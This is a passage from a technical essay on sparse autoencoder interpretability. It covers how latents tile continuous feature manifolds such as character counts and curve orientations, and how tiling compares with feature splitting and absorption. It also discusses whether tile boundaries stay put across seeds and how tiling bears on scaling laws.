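If all counts in that range are equally likely and we guess the middle, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 5.8 characters. A neighbouring latent is active from 45 to 65. Knowing whether it is also active narrows the range to ten characters and reduces the error to 2.9, even if we ignore how strongly each latent is active. Real latents don't have such sharp edges, so 2.9 is optimistic. But Gurnee and colleagues attribute their classifiers' typical error of five characters to noise in Haiku's own count, so the width of the latents may not be what limits the precision.

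Researchers often label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, which can also be misleading. A hill-shaped tuning curve is flat at its peak and steepest on its flanks, so small changes in the variable change the response most there. Butts and Goldman calculated how much a neuron's response narrows down the possible stimuli. For a model neuron with little noise, the best-identified stimuli were 37° to either side of the peak. With four times the noise, the best-identified stimulus was at the peak, because only a very high firing rate still stood out from the background.

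The cricket's four wind neurons resemble latents even more closely. Their tuning curves are cosines cut off at a threshold, with peaks 90° apart, much like the four ReLU latents that can rebuild a circle. At the measured noise level, a single neuron is most informative about winds 67° from its peak, near the edges of its range. Butts and Goldman also calculated how much information one neuron adds to the other three. It adds most on its flanks when noise is low, where its curve crosses its neighbours' curves when noise is three times as high, and at its peak when noise is five times as high.

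Butts and Goldman count any aspect of the stimulus that the plotted variable leaves out as noise. For a latent, this includes everything in the text other than the plotted variable. If this noise has little effect on a character-count latent, its strongest examples show the middle of its range, but its weaker activations do more to locate a token precisely.

### Curve detectors in an image model

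Researchers found individual neurons tiling an angle in InceptionV1, an image classifier, before they found tiling in language models. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one layer that respond to curved edges. Each has a preferred orientation and a bell-shaped tuning curve around it, and together the ten span all orientations. The response of the neuron they examined most closely falls to about zero at 45° from its preferred orientation. If the others are similar, an average of 2.5 are active for any one curve, about as many as among Haiku's character-count latents.

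These curve-detecting neurons formed while the network was trained only to classify photographs, without an autoencoder or its sparsity penalty. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the network's weights how it detects curves, and rebuilt the algorithm as a small artificial network.

InceptionV1's ten known curve neurons leave some orientations poorly covered. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network and found latents that closely match these neurons and others that fill several of the gaps. InceptionV1 therefore seems to represent some orientations with combinations of neurons, so the individual neurons are not a complete set of its curve detectors.

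The layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder split one of these neurons mainly into three latents, one for each of the two curves and one for both. Gorton suspected that the latent for both curves was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the highest activation of the double-curve latent fell, while the highest activations of the two single-curve latents rose. InceptionV1 was the same each time, so these changes came from the autoencoders, though this is only one example from what Gorton calls a very early report.

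### Wider ranges at larger counts

Gurnee and colleagues draw another parallel with biology. Haiku's latents for higher character counts cover wider ranges, and animals likewise represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. People can tell 5 objects from 10 at a glance more easily than 45 from 50.

The crosscoder probably didn't cause the widening. The classifiers, one for each count from 1 to 150, don't use a dictionary, and they also respond over wider ranges at larger counts.

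A more likely cause is the way Haiku counts. According to Gurnee and colleagues, several early attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, make a rough estimate by multiplying the number of tokens on the line by an average token length of about four characters. They then correct for tokens longer or shorter than average. If each token added an independent error, the uncertainty would grow with the square root of the count, so a count four times as large would have a range twice as wide. In animals, uncertainty usually grows in proportion to the number, which would make the range four times as wide. Comparing the widths of Haiku's ranges with these two predictions would show how closely its counting resembles that of animals.

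### Neurons and latents

A neuron with a hill-shaped tuning curve is a unit in the brain, and its firing affects other neurons whether or not anyone records it. A latent is part of the autoencoder, and the language model runs without it, so a latent may have a hill-shaped tuning curve because tiling lowers the autoencoder's loss.

Michaud and colleagues showed with their circle experiment that tiling can occur without a language model. We should therefore expect such tuning curves wherever activations lie on a curve, whether or not the network treats the curve as a set of pieces. Bhalla and colleagues add that several tilings can represent the same geometry equally well, which is another reason not to assume that the network uses a particular one.

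Sengupta and colleagues derived tiling from an objective that does not allow negative outputs, and most sparse autoencoders have the same constraint. This may still explain why neurons and latents have similar tuning curves, in which case the similarity would not be evidence about the language model.

Better evidence of population coding in Haiku comes from parts of the model itself. Gurnee and colleagues examined three of the attention heads that compare the character count with the line width, all in one layer, and found that each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so its output alone can't distinguish these cases. Its output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, while the second head's changes most between 5 and 15, and the third's between 10 and 20. The sum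 of the three outputs changes evenly across the whole range. When the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace that holds the number of characters remaining, Haiku's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a newline.

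## How does tiling differ from splitting a concept into subtypes?

A larger dictionary trained on the same activations often has several latents where a smaller one had a single latent. Finer tiling is one possible cause, but this also happens with categories that have no obvious underlying curve, which is where researchers first noticed it.

### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues named the effect feature splitting. They trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same layer of a small language model. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to have no pattern until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most and found that they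 encoded ordinary text.

The split between letters and digits matches a difference in what the model predicts next. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a digit is usually not another digit. The digit latent therefore promotes digits much less than the letter latent does.

Latents can merge as well as split as dictionaries grow, so splitting doesn't always produce a tree. The smallest dictionary had a general latent for "the" in mathematical text, which promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The largest had separate latents for "the" in machine learning, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and in abstract algebra, which promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". But some latents in the larger dictionaries descended from more than one latent in a smaller dictionary.

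Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, saw the same effect in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries also had latents for things that the smallest seemed to miss.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would learn an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries merge similar features because they have too few latents. This is plausible for a category with a fixed number of subtypes, but a continuous curve has no final set of features, because adding another latent can always lower the loss a little.

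### Four processes that look alike

With finer tiling, a circle covered by eight latents might be covered by 24 in a larger dictionary. The new latents differ only in which part of the circle they cover.

Splitting a concept into subtypes depends on distinctions the network represents. Suppose all base64 tokens share a direction $p$, and the network adds a direction $l$ for letters or $d$ for digits. A single base64 latent can't reproduce both $p + l$ and $p + d$, but two latents can. More latents don't improve the reconstruction unless the network distinguishes more kinds of base64.

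Absorption keeps the general latent but stops it from firing on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a network has a direction $p$ for words that start with S and a perpendicular direction $s$ for the word "snake", both of strength 1. On "snake", a dictionary with a latent for each direction has two active latents and an L1 norm of 2. A single latent pointing along $p + s$ can rebuild the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "snake" latent that also encodes the first letter, and an S latent that is inactive on "snake". A ReLU encoder can easily produce this exception, since encoder weights of $p - s$ give 1 on other S words and 0 on "snake".

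In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured absorption in the Gemma Scope autoencoders, using the first letters of words. To separate it from ordinary splitting, they first trained probes that predict the letter from only $k$ latents. The probe's F1 score for L jumped when $k$ rose from one to two, so two latents shared that letter, while a second latent hardly helped for N. They then counted cases in which the latents for a letter did not activate and a more specific latent carried the letter instead. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders.

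A larger dictionary can also learn combinations of features that the network represents separately. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, any coloured shape activates only one. This saves one active latent, as in the "snake" example, but "snake" always starts with S, whereas a blue object can have any shape.

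These processes can also affect a manifold that the dictionary tiles. For example, absorption could explain why some common tokens activate none of Haiku's latents for token length.

### Sorting a larger dictionary's latents

Leask and colleagues wanted to know how much of what a larger autoencoder learns is new and how much rearranges what a smaller one had already learned. Their method, stitching, inserts a latent from the larger autoencoder into the smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds information the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the error rises, the smaller autoencoder already had that information, which is now added twice.

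Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they instead compared each latent's decoder direction with all those in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, they called a latent novel if its highest cosine similarity was below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. For Gemma 2 2B, the threshold that best fitted their exploratory results was 0.4.

In a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder with 1,536 latents, 657 were novel compared with a smaller autoencoder with 768 latents. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller autoencoder lowered its error by almost 10%, which closed about half of the gap between the two. The remaining latents could replace groups of similar latents in the smaller autoencoder, and this almost always reduced the number of active latents.

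Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues describe them as an "interpolation or composition" of the smaller dictionary's latents, but the method doesn't distinguish the two. On a circle with eight latents, a new latent halfway between two neighbours has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with each. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions, a latent for "blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 with each, also above the threshold. The two cases differ in how the old latents combine, since "blue" can occur with any shape, whereas a tile on the circle is active only with its neighbours.

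A tile can also count as novel. If the smaller dictionary covers only one side of a circle, a latent on the other side has no close match. That latent adds missing information, but about a feature the smaller dictionary already partly represents.

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations more directly by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder represented each of 49,152 directions as a sum of about four out of 2,304 meta-latents. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini matched descriptions of meta-latents to one of five latents correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size.

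Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often not basic units. But the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include what is specific to each latent. A successful decomposition also doesn't show that a latent represents a combination of concepts. For example, a tile at 15° on a circle is 0.97 times the direction at 0° plus 0.26 times the direction at 90°, but neither of those directions has to be a concept of its own.

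### Latents that persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that splitting is less common than these results suggest. They assume a network has a fixed list of features and prove that, with suitable sparsity, larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They then trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. In dictionaries with about 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches in every larger dictionary.

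Their theory also predicts that a general latent lost through splitting should return in a still larger dictionary, alongside the more specific ones. They found examples of this in hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. In all three, the dictionaries recovered each level best at one of the two largest sizes. Splitting into subtypes may therefore be temporary, at least when the sparsity is right.

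This is good evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries simply replace general latents with narrower ones. But the hierarchies consist of categories, and a fixed list of features cannot include a continuum of directions.

Whether two tiles match would also depend on the measure of similarity. Peng and colleagues define recovery of a feature both by its direction and by the F1 score of its activations. Suppose a latent in one dictionary covers 45° of a circle, and a latent in a larger dictionary has the same direction but covers only 15°. The second latent is active on only a third of the first one's range, so the F1 score is 0.5 even though the directions match perfectly.

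### A split by line width

A latent on a curve can split without producing finer tiles. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found three character-count latents in Haiku that are all active at counts of about 20 to 45. One responds on lines of any width, another responds more strongly on long lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of the line. Finer tiling would instead have divided that range into shorter stretches.

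These latents would look like near-duplicates, as in dilution, if their activations were plotted only against the character count. Telling them apart requires plotting their activations against both the count and the line width. The latent for long lines then looks like a combination of two features, "20 to 45 characters so far" and "wide line".

Since width is continuous, one could also describe this latent as a tile on a surface whose coordinates are count and width. The two descriptions lead to different predictions for larger dictionaries. A dictionary that tiles the surface should keep dividing both coordinates, while one that only combines a few broad kinds of line with each range of counts should stop once it has every combination. Three latents are too few to decide between the two descriptions.

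### Tests that separate the processes

The examples suggest four tests for a family of latents that replaced a single latent in a smaller dictionary.

| Test | Finer tiling | Subtypes | Absorption | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the latents have a natural order? | yes, along the curve | usually not | no | a grid, with one axis per feature |
| Which are active together? | neighbours, if their ranges overlap | few or none | not the general latent and its exception | few or none |
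| What happens between two of them? | one fades out as the next fades in | often no such input exists | an abrupt exception | depends on the features |
| When does their number stop rising? | no fixed limit, but shrinking gains | at the number of subtypes | at the number of exceptions | at the number of combinations |

Order is easiest to check when the variable is known. Gurnee and colleagues found that the decoder directions of the character-count latents have the same ringing pattern of similarities as the curve. But an ordered family of latents is not necessarily a tiled curve, because categories can have an order too. For example, latents for places in San Francisco could reflect the city's map.

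Similarity between decoder directions is also an unreliable way to find a family of latents. Bhalla and colleagues took the three latents that best represented each of three manifolds in Llama (colours, weekdays and temperatures). Cosine similarity between the latents' decoder directions didn't separate the manifolds, but two measures based on joint activation did.

One of these measures fits an Ising model to the pattern of active and inactive latents. The model gives each pair of latents a coupling, which is positive if one latent is more likely to be active when the other is, and negative if it is less likely, after accounting for all the other latents. Bhalla and colleagues expect mostly positive couplings for subspace capture, strong negative ones for shattering and a mixture for dilution.

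The sign of the coupling can't distinguish shattering from subtypes, because subtypes that exclude each other should also have negative couplings. Overlapping tiles should be easier to recognise because, with the latents in order, neighbours should have positive couplings and latents farther apart should have negative ones. Three latents per manifold are too few to show this pattern clearly.

Another measure of joint activation can separate absorption from a clean split. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares two dictionaries by matching the energy of their latents, meaning the average squared activation. In its idealised model of a split, the old latent's energy divides among the new latents. In absorption, part of the energy stays with the general latent and the rest moves to the specific one. But the measure ignores the order of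 the new latents, and an old latent that breaks into tiles along a curve would divide its energy in much the same way as one that breaks into subtypes.

Inputs that fall between two values give stronger evidence, as long as they come from real text. Averaging the activations for "cat" and "dog" might activate both latents at half strength even if the network represents nothing in between, because the encoder computes weighted sums. Character count suits this test because ordinary text contains every value. Engels and colleagues used such inputs for weekdays, but they examined the network's activations rather than individual latents.

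Counting latents at several dictionary widths is informative only if the series is long enough to show whether the count levels off. The number of latents for base64 and San Francisco kept rising over three sizes, though neither is obviously a continuous variable. The character-count latents pass the other three tests for tiling, but Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, so their number may not keep rising. A better comparison would count the latents for a known curve and a known category in the same series of dictionaries.

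### What Matryoshka autoencoders do with manifolds

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are meant for hierarchies of concepts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once. For each of a series of sizes $m$, the first $m$ latents have to reconstruct the input without the others:

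$$\hat{x}^{(m)} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i.$$

This discourages absorption. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for words that start with S but none for "snake", the S latent has to be active on "snake" to keep the error low. Its activation is the same in all the nested dictionaries, so it stays active on "snake" even when a larger dictionary adds a latent for that word. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that early latents tend to represent general features, and later ones more specific features. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the design is good at isolating and removing particular concepts, but it doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

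The nesting might also reduce tiling. Suppose an early latent covers a wide arc of a circle and always has the activation that minimises its own error. At an angle $u$ from its direction, the remaining error has length $\sin u$ and is perpendicular to that direction. Because the circle lies in a plane, later latents need only two directions, one for each side, to correct the error anywhere on the arc, instead of a separate direction for each position. On a curve that twists through six dimensions, however, the error can point in many more directions, so later latents could still specialise in short stretches.

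The results for Llama don't show whether nesting reduces tiling, because Bhalla and colleagues averaged the results for their Matryoshka autoencoders with those for four other designs. Counting the latents that each design uses for weekdays or years would test this directly.

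## Do the boundaries between tiles stay the same when the autoencoder changes?

If an autoencoder's tiles reflect divisions that the network makes, separately trained autoencoders should place their boundaries at the same values. Boundaries that come from the autoencoder may instead move with its width, architecture or random seed, which sets the starting weights.

### Sliding tiles around a circle

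Take an autoencoder that tiles a circle centred on zero, and turn all its encoder patterns and decoder directions by the same angle in the circle's plane. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $R\theta$ for the turned ones, the loss on a point $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\,R\theta) = \mathcal{L}(R^{-1}x;\,\theta).$$

Each point on the circle has the same activations and the same length of error in the rotated autoencoder as the point it came from had in the original. If all points on the circle are equally common, the average loss is therefore the same for every rotation. With 24 evenly spaced latents, a 15° rotation moves each latent into its neighbor's place, so the boundaries stay the same, but any smaller rotation moves every boundary. The seed determines which of these equally good tilings training ends at.

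Tilings of a sphere have the same freedom. According to *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026), tiling the ordinary sphere for an arbitrary number of neurons is a variant of the Thomson problem, about how electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere, which has no known general solution. Different seeds might therefore produce different layouts as well as different rotations of one layout.

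Uneven data can keep the boundaries in the same place across seeds. On the weekday circle, ordinary text mostly falls at seven points, one for each day. Seven latents that point at the days reconstruct each one with an L1 norm of 1. Rotating the latents by half the spacing between days means each day needs two of them, which raises the norm to 1.11. An L1 penalty therefore favors the first arrangement, so autoencoders trained from different seeds should learn the same weekday latents.

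The ends of an interval also fix the boundaries between tiles, but only loosely. Suppose that ten equal tiles cover a short arc with two ends, and that one latent is active at a time. Sliding all ten tiles by half a tile leaves one end poorly covered and raises the mean squared error by 30%. If instead the middle boundary moves by half a tile and the tiles on either side stretch or shrink to make room, the error rises by only 3%. Moving the boundary nearest an end in the same way raises it by 7% to 10%. With $N$ tiles, moving the middle boundary by half a tile raises the error by a fraction $3/N^2$, so the ends of a finely tiled interval hardly constrain the boundaries near its middle.

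### Character count in dictionaries of different sizes

Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku dictionaries of different sizes divide the character count into similar ranges, which gradually widen at larger counts. The geometry of the decoder directions is also fairly consistent across these dictionaries. Every line starts at zero, which gives the count a natural endpoint. Gurnee and colleagues call this tiling "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it.

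An anchor at zero would explain why the first tiles agree across dictionaries. By the calculation above, its influence should weaken as the count grows, so dictionaries should agree less at large counts unless something else fixes the tile boundaries there. The uneven frequency of counts might do this. Large counts are rarer than small ones because a count of 100, for example, occurs only on lines of at least 100 characters.

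An anchor also doesn't explain why the tiles keep the same width. A larger dictionary could start its tiles at zero and still use twice as many, each half as wide. The width more likely stays the same because finer tiles bring diminishing returns.

These results don't contradict the symmetry argument, which concerns closed loops. They also come from changing the dictionary's size, and Gurnee and colleagues don't report what happens when only the seed changes.

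### How many latents reappear with another seed?

The 2024 paper *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* tested two seeds at three layers and describes its training runs as robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and varying only the starting weights.

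To compare the two, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder patterns and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the others. Many of these unmatched latents still had a clear meaning, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

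Paulo and Belrose mention curved features as a possible cause, because different seeds might approximate the same curve with different straight directions. Bhalla and colleagues similarly suggest that several equivalent tilings of one manifold could explain why dictionaries appear unstable. Neither group tested this by training autoencoders with several seeds and comparing their tiles on a known manifold.

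Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they searched every other dictionary for a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. They call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. They also tried other designs, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.

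| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Longer training reduced the instability without removing it. In the main TopK setting, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

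### Would a moved tile count as unstable?

A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, which is wide compared with most tiles. If 24 evenly spaced latents cover a circle, every direction in its plane lies within 7.5° of one of them, so however far the tiles slide, each has a match in the other dictionary with a similarity of at least 0.99. Even with only four latents, the nearest match is at most 45° away, which is just close enough to meet the 0.7 threshold. On a cone, the directions are even closer together. Sliding such tiles around a circle therefore cannot produce the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues counted.

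Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test, which counts a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder are paired with the same partner. A tile halfway between two others might fail this test because its encoder is paired with one and its decoder with the other, but it would be very similar to both. Paulo and Belrose found that when the two pairings disagreed, the similarity was usually low in both, which suggests that few of their unmatched latents were slightly moved tiles.

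The L1 results support the same conclusion. The symmetry argument applies to both L1 and TopK autoencoders, yet the L1 autoencoders had almost no unstable latents. Either the threshold hides the movement of tiles, or tiles that can move freely are rare.

Manifolds could cause more of the measured instability where an autoencoder spans them instead of tiling them. Suppose a feature fills all directions of an $m$-dimensional subspace evenly, and each seed represents it with $2m$ latents along randomly rotated axes. The chance that a latent has a partner in another dictionary with a similarity of at least 0.7 is then as follows.

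| Embedding dimension | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 14 | 5% |

The latents spanning a subspace would count as unstable only if the subspace had at least about 14 dimensions, far more than the weekday circle or the character-count curve has. Using more latents to cover a subspace would make matches more likely.

Spanning could also help explain the difference between the designs. If a TopK autoencoder can activate enough latents to span a subspace, its loss is the same whichever axes it uses there. An L1 penalty favours particular axes whenever the data fill the subspace unevenly, so different seeds are more likely to learn the same ones. In line with this, Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable TopK latents from 5.3% to 11.8%.

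They also found that unstable latents from different seeds span much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. By their measure, this subspace has an effective dimension of 450 to 500, which is 59% to 65% of the dimension of GPT-2's activation space. A subspace this large could contain many manifolds, but it isn't evidence of any particular one. The unstable latents also don't look much like tiles of continuous variables. Automatic explanations of them often mention fragments of words, and 38.9% include "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

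To show that a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions confined to one plane. TopK autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The learned latents must have leaned out of the plane or left part of it uncovered, because four or more latents spaced evenly within the plane would always have matched at the threshold of 0.7, however they were rotated. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their experiments don't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises from a shared subspace.

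### Tying the dictionary to the data

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) found, in tests on vision models, that small changes to the training data led ordinary sparse autoencoders to learn markedly different dictionaries. Older dictionary learning methods were more stable but reconstructed the data less well. Archetypal autoencoders were more stable than ordinary sparse autoencoders because each decoder vector had to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

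The restriction rules out directions that point away from the data, but it wouldn't fix the positions of tiles on an evenly sampled circle. The weighted averages of points on a circle fill a disc, which looks the same after any rotation. With a limited sample of activations, the disc becomes a polygon, and its corners might make tile positions slightly more consistent across seeds.

### Comparing architectures on a known manifold

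Bhalla and colleagues used optimal transport to compare autoencoders of different architectures. This method assigns each latent a weight, then finds the way to move the weights from one dictionary's latents to the other's that keeps the total dissimilarity between matched latents as low as possible. One latent's weight can be split among several latents in the other dictionary.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the autoencoders in three ways. The decoder directions aligned only weakly, especially for SpaDE, whose latents represent locations. Activations on random text were slightly more consistent, and activations on the points of a single manifold aligned strongly. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders' latents together encode the same geometry, but that the individual latents depend on the architecture and training.

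Some of this agreement would arise in any set of accurate autoencoders because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, activations that allow a good reconstruction must preserve the geometry. The boundaries can also move while alignment stays strong. On a manifold, the activations of all the relevant latents depend on the same variable, so a tile that has moved slightly still overlaps its counterpart. A useful baseline would be the alignment between one dictionary's tiles and the same tiles shifted by half the distance between neighboring tiles.

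### Measuring overlap instead of direction

Suvorikova and colleagues propose a comparison that could detect such movement. Suppose that one latent has activation $a_t$ on token $t$, and a latent in the other dictionary has activation $b_t$. The similarity is the cosine between these two lists of activations:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t a_t\, b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}}.$$

$\rho$ is 1 if the two activations are proportional on every input and 0 if the latents are never active together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that $\rho$ can be 0 or 1 whether the decoder directions are identical or perpendicular. Sliding the 24 tiles on a circle by half a spacing leaves the decoder similarity at 0.99, but lowers $\rho$ to about 0.5 if the tiles only touch at their edges, or to about 0.72 if neighbours overlap as in the ideal two-latent code.

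Their method then uses optimal transport to distribute each latent's energy over the latents of the other dictionary, at a cost of $2(1 - \rho)$ per unit. Two latents can therefore match partially, and the match can be stronger in one direction than in the other. In one pair of autoencoders for TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, two latents both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the energy that the second received. A narrow tile inside a wider one would produce this pattern, as would a subtype inside a category.

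Suvorikova and colleagues also compared seeds in GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and a larger TinyStories model. Latents that together carried about 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement between dictionaries. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that the latents active least often tend to have no match. The amount of disagreement can also depend on the text. In TinyStories-1M it was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on those about animals, although the larger models showed no consistent difference. An average over ordinary text could therefore miss a change that affects only dates or line positions.

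### An experiment with many seeds

Manifolds probably explain only a small part of the instability measured so far, because most movement of tiles goes undetected at the usual threshold. For the same reason, we can't use these measurements to determine whether the boundaries move. Finding out would take an experiment with many seeds and two kinds of variable, one circular and one bounded.

The date within the year is a good circular variable to test in models that arrange dates in a loop, and the character count is a good bounded one. Researchers could train 20 or more autoencoders of the same width and design on the same data, changing only the seed. Gemma Scope's public dictionaries wouldn't be suitable because they all started from the same seed, as its developers told Paulo and Belrose. The training text should contain each date about equally often, because a surplus of dates around Christmas,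 for example, could hold a tile in place there with every seed.

For each seed, the tuning curves would give the positions of the tiles' peaks. If $N$ evenly spaced tiles cover the year and one of them peaks at the angle $\varphi_s$ for seed $s$, the agreement between $S$ seeds is

$$R = \left|\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} e^{iN\varphi_s}\right|.$$

The choice of tile doesn't matter, since moving to the next one adds a full turn to $N\varphi_s$. If the boundaries fall in the same places for every seed, $R$ is 1. If they fall at random, $R$ is about 0.2 for 20 seeds. Seeds with different numbers of tiles would need separate comparisons. For the character count, the simplest measure is how far each peak moves between seeds, relative to the distance to the next peak. The peaks near the start of the line should move least.

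The same test on artificial points from a circle and an arc would show whether training behaves as the symmetry argument predicts. If the tiles shift between autoencoders on the artificial points but stay in place on a language model's activations for dates, something in those activations must fix their positions.

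## Does tiling distort the scaling laws of sparse autoencoders?

Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better, and the error falls so smoothly with width that researchers can predict it for sizes they have not yet trained. But the error could fall the same way whether the extra latents represent features that narrower dictionaries missed or only split feature manifolds that those dictionaries already covered into smaller pieces.

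### How error falls with width

Gao and colleagues measured this trend in 2024 with TopK autoencoders, mainly on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They divided the squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation, so an autoencoder that does no better than the average scores 1. They trained each autoencoder until it stopped improving and fitted a single formula to different dictionary widths $n$ and numbers of active latents $k$:

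$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

For $k = 50$, this becomes

$$L \approx 1.68\,n^{-0.18} + 0.19.$$

The first term is a power law that falls by about a third with each tenfold increase in width. The second term doesn't depend on width. At 100,000 latents the two terms are about equal, so according to the formula, even an infinitely wide dictionary would only halve the error.

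The power law becomes steeper when more latents are allowed to be active, and flatter when the language model is larger. Gao and colleagues suggest that the constant term might come from unstructured noise in the activations, which is hard for a dictionary to compress.

They also measured whether single latents could predict known properties of a text, such as its language, and whether simple patterns of tokens could explain when latents activate. These measures generally improved with width, so wider dictionaries seem to gain useful latents, but they don't show what share of the extra latents represents new features. A wide dictionary can also waste many latents without any tiling, because some never activate. Up to 90% were inactive in training runs without countermeasures, and 7% were inactive in the 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4.

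### Dividing a dictionary among features

To work out how tiling would affect the scaling laws, Michaud and colleagues adapted Brill's (2024) theory of how neural networks improve with size. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* treats data as clusters of very different sizes, each with its own function to learn. A network has limited capacity and uses it wherever that reduces the error most. Michaud and colleagues replaced the clusters with features and the capacity with latents.

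Their model rests on three assumptions. Each latent is active only when one particular feature is present, its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and the subspaces of different features are at right angles. The squared errors of the features then add up by Pythagoras's theorem, and so do their L1 or L0 penalties. If feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and has $n_i$ latents, the average loss of a dictionary with $N$ latents is

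$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on the feature when it is present. Training then amounts to choosing how many latents each feature gets.

The assumptions cannot hold exactly. A space with a few thousand dimensions has only a few thousand perpendicular directions, but superposition allows many more features. Absorption also violates the assumption that each latent belongs to one feature. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge both problems and accept the assumptions for simplicity. The sum also doesn't describe TopK autoencoders well, because their features must share the $k$ latents that can be active on each token.

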